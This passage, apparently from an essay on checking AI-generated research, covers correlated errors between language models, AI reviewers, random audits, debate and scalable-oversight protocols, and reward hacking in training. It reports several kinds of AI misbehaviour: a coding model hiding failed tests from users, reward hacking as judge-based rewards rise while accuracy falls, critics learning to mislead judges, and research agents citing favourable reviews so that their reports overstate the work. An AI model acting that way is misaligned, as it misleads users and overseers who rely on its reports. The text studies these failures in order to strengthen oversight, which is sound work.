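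Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks. An agent that makes each of 50 decisions correctly with probability 0.98, and cannot repair mistakes, gets all of them right only 36% of the time. Sous, a co-author of the Yale study, writes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that within a research project the models drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. Exact checks can interrupt this accumulation of errors, but only at decisions for which such checks exist.

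A high benchmark score is therefore evidence that an agent can carry out the calculation it has set itself, but much weaker evidence that it chose the right calculation. Even on defined problems, a correct final number doesn't show that the argument behind it is complete. *PHYRD* (2026), which tested whether agents can reproduce and extend published theoretical work, found that the remaining failures included missing arguments as well as faulty algebra.

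### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

If people can't check every AI-generated result, a second AI system could. How much this helps depends on whether the second system misses the same errors as the first. Software engineers began to study this question in the 1970s. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. This was expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new interest in the idea now that language models can write programs cheaply.

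The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the programs passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

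The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed in about 700 of the million cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed at once, and in two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 cases would have had more than one failure.

A second program was still useful. A randomly chosen pair failed together in about 13 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together in about 0.4 cases per million, less than a thirtieth of the observed rate.

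Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of describing it inaccurately. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to individual mistakes in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. They concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have done much to prevent these shared failures.

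### The formula for joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independence is too much to expect. Some cases are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular case. Two programmers who never communicate both fail on that case with probability $\theta^2$, so for a single case the failures are independent. The joint failure rate over all cases is the average of $\theta^2$. Since the variance of $\theta$ is $\langle\theta^2\rangle-\langle\theta\rangle^2$,

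$$P(\text{both fail})=\langle\theta^2\rangle=\langle\theta\rangle^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the result if failures are independent. The second term is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 95% of cases are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 5% are hard, with a failure rate of 81%. The mean failure rate is

$$0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.81=0.05$$

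and the joint failure rate is

$$0.95\times0.01^2+0.05\times0.81^2=0.033$$

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail in $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of cases. The true rate is 3.3%, about thirteen times as high. When the first program fails, the second also fails about two times in three, probably because the case is a hard one.

More programs of the same kind bring little further improvement:

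| Number of programs | All fail, if independent | All fail, with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.7% |

Now let the second program use a different method, so that its failure rates are $\theta_B$ instead of $\theta_A$. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, survey models of this situation, in which the variance becomes a covariance:

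$$P(\text{both fail})=\langle\theta_A\rangle\langle\theta_B\rangle+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If method B fails on 5% of both easy and hard cases, the covariance is zero and the joint failure rate drops to 0.25%, even though B is no more accurate than A. If B does well where A does badly, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

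The lattice calculations of the axial charge fit this formula, with excited states as the difficulty that every group faced.

Two calculations can also both be wrong on the same case but give different answers. If the correct answer is 10 and they give 12 and 15, comparing them reveals a problem. The dangerous cases are when both give the same wrong answer, or when a checker reads a wrong answer and accepts it.

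### Shared errors among language models

The results of Ansari and colleagues show that running the same model again, the easiest second check, gives little protection against errors. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each question four times, and the table uses the study's corrected question sets.

| Benchmark | One attempt fails | All four fail | All four would fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 21% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
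| CMT-Benchmark | 13% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| CritPt | 13% | 5.6% | 0.02% |

The percentages in the third column represent only ten, one and three questions, and a few of those questions may still have flaws. Even so, the excess on HLE-Physics is about fortyfold. The attempts often failed for the same reason. In a problem about an exploding projectile, all four used a centre-of-mass rule that doesn't hold when the fragments can land at different times.

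Using a model from another company to check results should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, choosing among the wrong answers at random would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

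Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. This matters because two good models agree often simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of cases. Only agreement beyond that level is a sign of shared errors. A simple version of the measure is

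$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

so an observed agreement of 91% would give $\kappa=0.5$. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give to each. Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were.

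Two stronger models can share a larger fraction of their errors than two weaker ones and still both be wrong less often. Suppose two weak models are each wrong in 20% of cases, and the second is wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is. Both are then wrong in 8% of cases. If two stronger models are each wrong in 5% of cases and the overlap is 70%, both are wrong in only 3.5%. But the second strong model can expose at most 30% of the first one's errors, compared with up to 60% for the weak pair, so the check is less useful even though the results are more reliable.

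The Yale audit suggests caution about the trend, because flawed questions could produce some of the correlation among strong models. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the models that solve it correctly all give the same answer and are all marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Finding out how much of the correlation they explain would require repeating the measurements on questions that experts have audited.

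Flawed questions can't explain all of the shared errors. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the black-hole problem described above required areas, even though three companies had trained them separately. If their final numbers had matched, a vote among the five agents would have chosen the wrong answer. With web search, Gemini and GLM both found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. All the models could go wrong at the same points in the physics, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Schwartz also found that GPT, Gemini and Claude had all missed the same terms in a few places.

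Using models from different developers seems to reduce the overlap in errors, because they sometimes fail in different places, as the two behind LQCDMaster did. Changing the information available to a model can also help. In one problem, Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data in the question, but only when it had web search. In another, it set up an equation wrongly only when it had no web search. Comparing the runs with and without search would have revealed both mistakes. In a third problem, however, it drew the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series in both runs.

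The covariance formula suggests that the choice of checker should depend on which cases it fails on as well as how often it fails. Evaluating an integral numerically may be slower and less precise than a language model's algebra, but it doesn't share the model's tendency to take a formula from the wrong paper.

### AI systems as reviewers

A reviewer has to notice errors in a finished argument, which is a different task from repeating a calculation. Researchers can test this ability by planting errors in sound papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined a main claim, producing 713 test cases. The best of five models, GPT-5, included the planted error in its top ten candidate errors 39% of the time.

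Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The 6% probably understates the model's accuracy, because any real errors it found that were not already known would have been counted as mistakes.

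Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *To Err Is Human* by having experts judge each complaint directly. They used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published machine-learning papers. The experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes (83%), most of them minor. This percentage doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. The checker may have reported nothing in the papers with the most serious errors.

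All three studies used models from 2025, which are much weaker than current ones. Astra's corrections to the expert answers in TheoPhysEval are better evidence of what an AI reviewer can do now, although Astra had the advantage of having solved each problem itself, so it could compare its solution with the human one line by line. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who had contributed one of the wrong answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day. He told Kagan-Kans that it has "something to say" about almost all of them. His account would show how good a reviewer Astra is only if we knew how many of those comments were correct.

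False alarms matter because most results may be sound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results contain a serious error, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also objects to 20% of the sound results. Someone then has to investigate 260 objections, of which only 80 are right. Of the 740 results that pass, 20 are wrong, so the review has reduced the error rate from 10% to 2.7%. This improvement depends on the reviewer being able to recognise the errors.

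Kirgis and colleagues observed agents that received such reviews while they worked. The reviews came from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The separate copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later identified. For the study of changed data, it objected that the failure of six methods did not prove that no method would work.

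The agents responded to the reviews mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not redesign the experiments. The reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports while giving less weight to the harsher reviews. A person who read only those reports would have thought the work was better than it was.

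The separate copy rejected two papers that deserved rejection, but this does not show that it can tell good papers from bad ones, because a program that rejected every paper would have done the same. To measure the copy's accuracy as a reviewer, the researchers would also have to give it good papers on the same questions, such as the ones the human authors had written, and count how many of those it rejected.

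## Applying the practices to automated research

Suppose an automated research pipeline, a chain of research agents that takes a question to a reported result with little human work, produces two results. One is a lattice value for the nucleon's axial charge, 1.26 ± 0.02. The other is a finding that a new training method makes a coding model more honest. The model hid a failed test from its user in 60 of 2,000 tasks after standard training, and in 8 of 2,000 after the new training. Nobody has read the code behind either result. Physicists know how to check the axial charge at almost every stage, but much less of that knowledge applies to the training method.

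### Exact checks

A pipeline can run an exact check only if theory supplies one, and QCD supplies many. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* lists symmetries, scaling, renormalisation and Ward identities (exact relations that follow from a symmetry) as natural tests of AI agents in lattice work. A good test of code for the axial charge is to compute the vector charge, which takes almost the same code with one matrix changed. The vector charge is the number of up quarks minus the number of down quarks, so for a proton it must be 2 − 1 = 1. Many sign errors and misplaced indices would give a different value.

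However, the heavier states that contaminate a proton signal have the same vector charge as the proton, so the measured vector charge is 1 with or without them. If the pipeline left only 1 fm between creating and absorbing the proton, it could get the correct vector charge but an axial charge 9% too low, an error about as large as the one lattice groups made for ten years.

No theory predicts how often a trained model should hide a failed test, but the pipeline can check for errors in how it handles the data. If it compares a model with itself, the two rates of hiding failed tests should differ only by chance. If it randomly shuffles the labels recording how each transcript's model was trained, the difference should average to zero. A grading program that marked every transcript as honest would pass both checks. Adding transcripts with known lies would reveal that failure, but would test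 only for the kinds of lie that someone thought to include.

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for checking a data analysis, and they often learn only afterwards whether one was correct, as Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich note in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026). But some mistakes only make an analysis less efficient. A program that keeps 60% of the interesting collisions instead of 80% needs more data, but it doesn't bias the result if physicists know the percentage. Similarly, a poorly trained neural sampler with an exact acceptance step needs more computing time but doesn't bias the result. A laboratory can concentrate its checking where a mistake would change the answer, and let agents improvise where a mistake would only waste time.

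### Error budgets

An error budget needs a list of error sources. For the axial charge, physicists have a list that includes statistics, lattice spacing, box size and excited states, and an automated pipeline can reuse it.

For the training method, someone has to write the list, and the easiest item to calculate may be the least important. Counts of 8 and 60 have statistical errors of about 2.8 and 7.7, so the rates are 0.4% ± 0.14% and 3.0% ± 0.39%. They differ by 2.6 percentage points, more than six times the combined error. But training is also random, and if the rate varies by one percentage point between otherwise identical runs, comparing one run of each method adds an error of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, points. The difference is then less than twice the total error, and testing on more tasks would not fix that. Five runs of each method would reduce the total error to about 0.7 points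 but require five times as much training.

| Source of error in the honesty result | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Finite number of tasks | Count the incidents and apply the formula |
| Randomness in training | Repeat the training with different random numbers |
| Mistakes by the grading program | Have people regrade a random sample |
| Choice of tasks | Repeat the test with tasks from other sources |
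| Use on larger models | Train several sizes and extrapolate |
| Different behaviour outside tests | Monitor the model in use, and look for differences |

The last two rows are the weakest. Symanzik's theory gives lattice physicists the form of the curve they use to extrapolate to zero spacing. Nobody has a comparable theory of how honesty changes with model size. Monitoring can begin only after people start relying on the model, and rare failures are hard to find beforehand. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 2,000 tasks has a 2% chance of including one.

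### Copies of one model

An agent system like the one Gao and colleagues built can program a lattice measurement in minutes instead of hours. A laboratory could therefore ask for a second program for every measurement, which few human groups have the resources to write. Running the measurement takes as much computing time as before, so a full second calculation of the axial charge would still require a lot of it. For the training method, a second grading program would take very little work, but a second set of training runs would take as much computing as the first.

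Language models share many of their errors, so five programs written by copies of one model are not five independent checks. The laboratory can make the checks more independent by changing the model, the documents it can access and, most usefully, the method. For the axial charge, it could require one agent to fit a plateau and another to use the summation method, which handles excited states differently. For the honesty result, it could compare the test logs directly with what the model told the user, instead of using the grading program. This comparison would share few of a language model's weaknesses, but it would miss lies about anything the logs don't record.

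Blind analysis transfers fairly well. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich recommend that agents tune their procedures only on simulated data and use the real data once, for the final test. In the honesty study, the agents could develop the training method on one set of tasks while a separate system held back the final set. Whoever grades the transcripts should not know which training produced them.

Panels are harder to replace with AI systems. FLAG's members belong to competing collaborations and have reputations to lose. A copy of a model has no reputation to lose if it approves a bad result. Its developer may, but then the same developer has a stake in every copy's verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three to seven AI judges and found that none of the methods it used to combine their opinions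 significantly improved accuracy. In groups of a single model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, so a panel of AI systems should at least include different models.

### Random audits

If nobody can check all of a pipeline's work, people can check a random part of it. Suppose that 3 of 100 steps are bad and an auditor checks 30, leaving 70 unchecked. The chance that all three bad steps are among those 70 is

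$$\frac{70}{100}\times\frac{69}{99}\times\frac{68}{98}=0.34$$

so the audit catches at least one of them 66% of the time. The result depends strongly on how many steps are bad:

| Bad steps out of 100 | Chance that checking 30 catches at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95 |
| 3 | 66% | 63 |
| 10 | 98% | 25 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad step. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the 66% falls to 56%. The auditor also has to choose the steps at random after the work is complete, from a record that the agents can't edit. An audit of the reported steps would not find the unreported reruns in Epoch AI's study.

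Audits work best when a wrong result requires many wrong steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it uses change. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be wrong, and $k$ random checks miss all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, 59 checks then have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer, whether the computation uses a thousand answers or a million.

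The honesty result is robust in this sense. The new method's advantage is 52 incidents, so it would disappear only if at least 52 labels were wrong in its favour. Those labels could only be among the 1,992 transcripts that the grading program marked honest after the new training and the 60 it marked dishonest after the standard training. If the advantage is false, a transcript picked at random from these 2,052 has at least about a 1 in 39 chance of being mislabelled. To have a 95% chance of finding a wrong label, people would have to read about 117 transcripts, which would take about 20 hours at ten minutes each. This audit would not test whether the tasks were representative or the training runs typical.

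A long derivation is not robust, because a single wrong sign can change the result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation. If the output depends on every answer being right, a verifier has to check them all.

For robust computations, a verifier also has to prevent the AI system from adjusting its answers to fit earlier questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do this by restoring the system to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the others. They prove that a cheating system has at most a one in three chance of passing the check, and repeating the check lowers that chance. The guarantee holds only if restoring the saved state erases everything the system has learned since. In a small experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the verifier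 needed about 76 queries to check computations that themselves made up to 67 million queries. Checking the largest computation took an eighth of the time needed to repeat it, excluding a one-time setup.

### Debate

In debate, one AI system defends a result and a second looks for a bad step in it, so nobody has to rely on chance to find one. A person or a weaker model then judges the dispute. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018.

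As a small example, start with 1 and double it eight times. The correct result is 256, but the defender says 260.

1. The judge asks for the value halfway. The defender says 16, which is correct.
2. The challenger disputes the second half, from 16 to 260 in four doublings. The defender gives its midpoint as 64, which is also correct.
3. The challenger disputes the last two doublings, from 64 to 260. The defender now says 130 for the value in between.
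4. The challenger disputes the single step from 64 to 130. The judge doubles 64, gets 128, and rules against the defender.

If the start of a computation is right and the end is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, so an honest challenger who can recognise it always has something to dispute. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a computation of a million steps takes twenty rounds, and the judge examines only one step.

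*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that this works for long computations that rely on human judgement. If the computation takes $T$ steps and needs memory $S$, the honest side's work grows only as $T\log T$ and the judge's as $S\log T$, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

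People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also treats judgements as random. It then requires that if every judgement's probabilities shift by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\delta$. The number of judgements needed grows as $K^2$ but does not depend on $T$. The constants are far from practical. For $K=1$, the protocol as written would require roughly twenty million human judgements of the disputed step. The proof was meant to show that a limit exists, and a real debate would have to use far fewer judgements and accept a weaker guarantee.

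The theorems also assume that someone with enough time could check the whole argument step by step, and that the debaters can predict what a human would say about each step. A lattice derivation probably meets the first condition, but an argument that a training method is safe may not, because people disagree about which steps would show that the method is safe.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A challenger may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose the defender says that a very large number is prime, and splits this into a thousand claims, each that the number has no factors in a certain range. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but to say which of the thousand claims is false, the challenger would have to find a factor, which can be beyond any computer.

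In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the challenger's task to giving each smaller claim a probability of being true. The defender then has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the defender can't do this and gains almost nothing. They prove that an honest challenger can keep a dishonest defender's average winnings low without much more computation than the defender uses. The computation required includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ smaller claims, which is about 33,000 for five claims and a billion for ten, so the argument has to branch very little at each stage.

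A defender with a correct argument can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the mistake, so a theorem about checking AI systems needed the same kind of outside scrutiny as a lattice result.

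Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender splits a claim into smaller ones, and the challenger either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them or picks one to examine. In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a question support it, and the defender says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the defender has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. All of these are among the two thirds, so a random check there finds one with probability

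$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

which corresponds to $\rho=4$. If the defender had said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and the challenger would have to check all 50. In this protocol, the defender loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

With $d$ levels of smaller claims, one pass finds a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho=4$ and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 passes are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking everything would take almost a million judgements if there were 99 papers or claims at each level. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than the previous protocol gave. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

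The restriction to stable arguments excludes much of theoretical physics. In a 100-step derivation where every step must be right, $\rho$ is 100, so random selection saves no work. The halving procedure can handle such a derivation only if the challenger can find the wrong step. Exact checks such as gauge independence can show that a mistake exists, but the challenger still has to locate it.

### Experiments with debate

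Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, then read AI-generated arguments and choose again. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, did not improve accuracy. The experiment deliberately included many people who began with a false belief about the topic, so the gain is encouraging, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

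Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They used programming and logic problems with known answers and paired five stronger models with weaker judges. Adding a critic helped in three pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them. In the other two, neither condition held. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but a laboratory can easily test both conditions before relying on an AI critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

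### Honest error and optimisation

The most serious objection to applying lattice physicists' practices to automated research is that they were developed to catch honest mistakes. A programmer is no more likely to get a sign wrong in places nobody will check. But if an AI system's reward in training depends on passing a check, training reinforces whatever passes, including wrong answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on a weaker model's judgments of its solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the model's accuracy. As training continued, the rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model was improving.

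They then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the rewards came from the correct answers. The greater benefit was that accuracy no longer fell after the peak. This matters because without the correct answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

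Debate alone did not remove the problem. In early experiments, critics with no length limit soon won almost every time. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room for good explanations. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

Even without training, wrong results can get past a check if a pipeline keeps submitting results until one passes. If a check accepts 5% of wrong results, there is a 99.4% chance that it will accept at least one out of 100. A laboratory therefore needs to know how many attempts came before a successful check.

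One reply is that some checks are too strict for this to matter. If a formula matches 170 digits that played no part in finding it, even a billion attempts would not make a chance match plausible. Hidden reference answers also help, because a system can't adapt to answers that never affect its rewards. Kenton and colleagues could detect the falling accuracy only because they had kept such answers.

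This reply is right about whatever the checks cover, but it has little bearing on the rest. Suppose a set of checks covers 80% of the places where a mistake could occur. If a program contains three mistakes in random places, the chance that all three escape is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so a clean result is good evidence about the whole program. But if training has rewarded the system for passing those same checks, mistakes in the covered 80% will have become rare, while those in the other 20% may be as common as ever. A clean result is then no longer much evidence about the uncovered part. A missing constant in the finite part of a loop calculation could be such a mistake if nobody had published a result to compare it with.

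Hidden references also require someone to know the answer. For the axial charge, a laboratory can include quantities that experts have calculated but not published. For the honesty result, it can plant failed tests and see whether the model reports them. Neither covers behaviour that nobody knows how to test. Once developers use a reference to choose between versions of a system, the reference starts to influence training and becomes less informative. A laboratory should therefore use some checks to improve the pipeline and reserve others for the final evaluation.

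### Proposed standards

Physicists have begun to write rules for this kind of work. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of articles intended to set statistical standards for machine learning in fundamental physics. In one of them, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich ask researchers to state which statistical question a model is used to answer and at which stage of the analysis, and to verify the model whenever they apply it to data unlike its training data. They also want discovery claims to be independently validated and to hold up when the method changes. Unlike FLAG's criteria, these guidelines have no numerical limits, so two referees could apply them to the same paper and disagree.

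*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, found that developers release code more often than they provide evidence that their systems' claims are true. None of the systems based on language models had an externally validated check within its research loop. The survey proposes a shared record in which AI systems register their hypotheses in advance, which would make it harder to report only the best of many results. For the honesty study, that would mean registering the tasks, the number of training runs and the grading rules before the first run. The survey also calls for tests of whether the score a system optimises tracks scientific validity.

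Opinions differ on how much verification will limit AI's usefulness to science. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright argues that AI systems already propose ideas faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can test them. He recommends automated checks, closer links to established theory, better benchmarks, and human oversight where a question needs judgement. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich say that checking an agent's complex analysis can be as hard as writing it.

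There is also evidence that checking can take less work. Lundstrum found that the human effort in his calculations hardly grew with the number of diagrams, because Claude could apply code that he had already tested to hundreds of them. Gao and colleagues argue that physicists have avoided unconventional measurements because the programming took too long, and agents can now write the program and a second one to check it against. Lattice physicists will soon have more experience to draw on. The US Department of Energy is funding a project called "Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Physicist Joins Genesis Effort to Use AI To Understand the Universe* (2026).

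Both views fit the two imagined results. Once someone has chosen the checks for the axial charge, agents can run most of them in minutes, and the main remaining need is computing time for longer separations between source and sink. Checking the honesty result requires repeated training runs, people to read transcripts, and tasks from outside the original set. Faster agents would help with the programming, which is a small part of the work.
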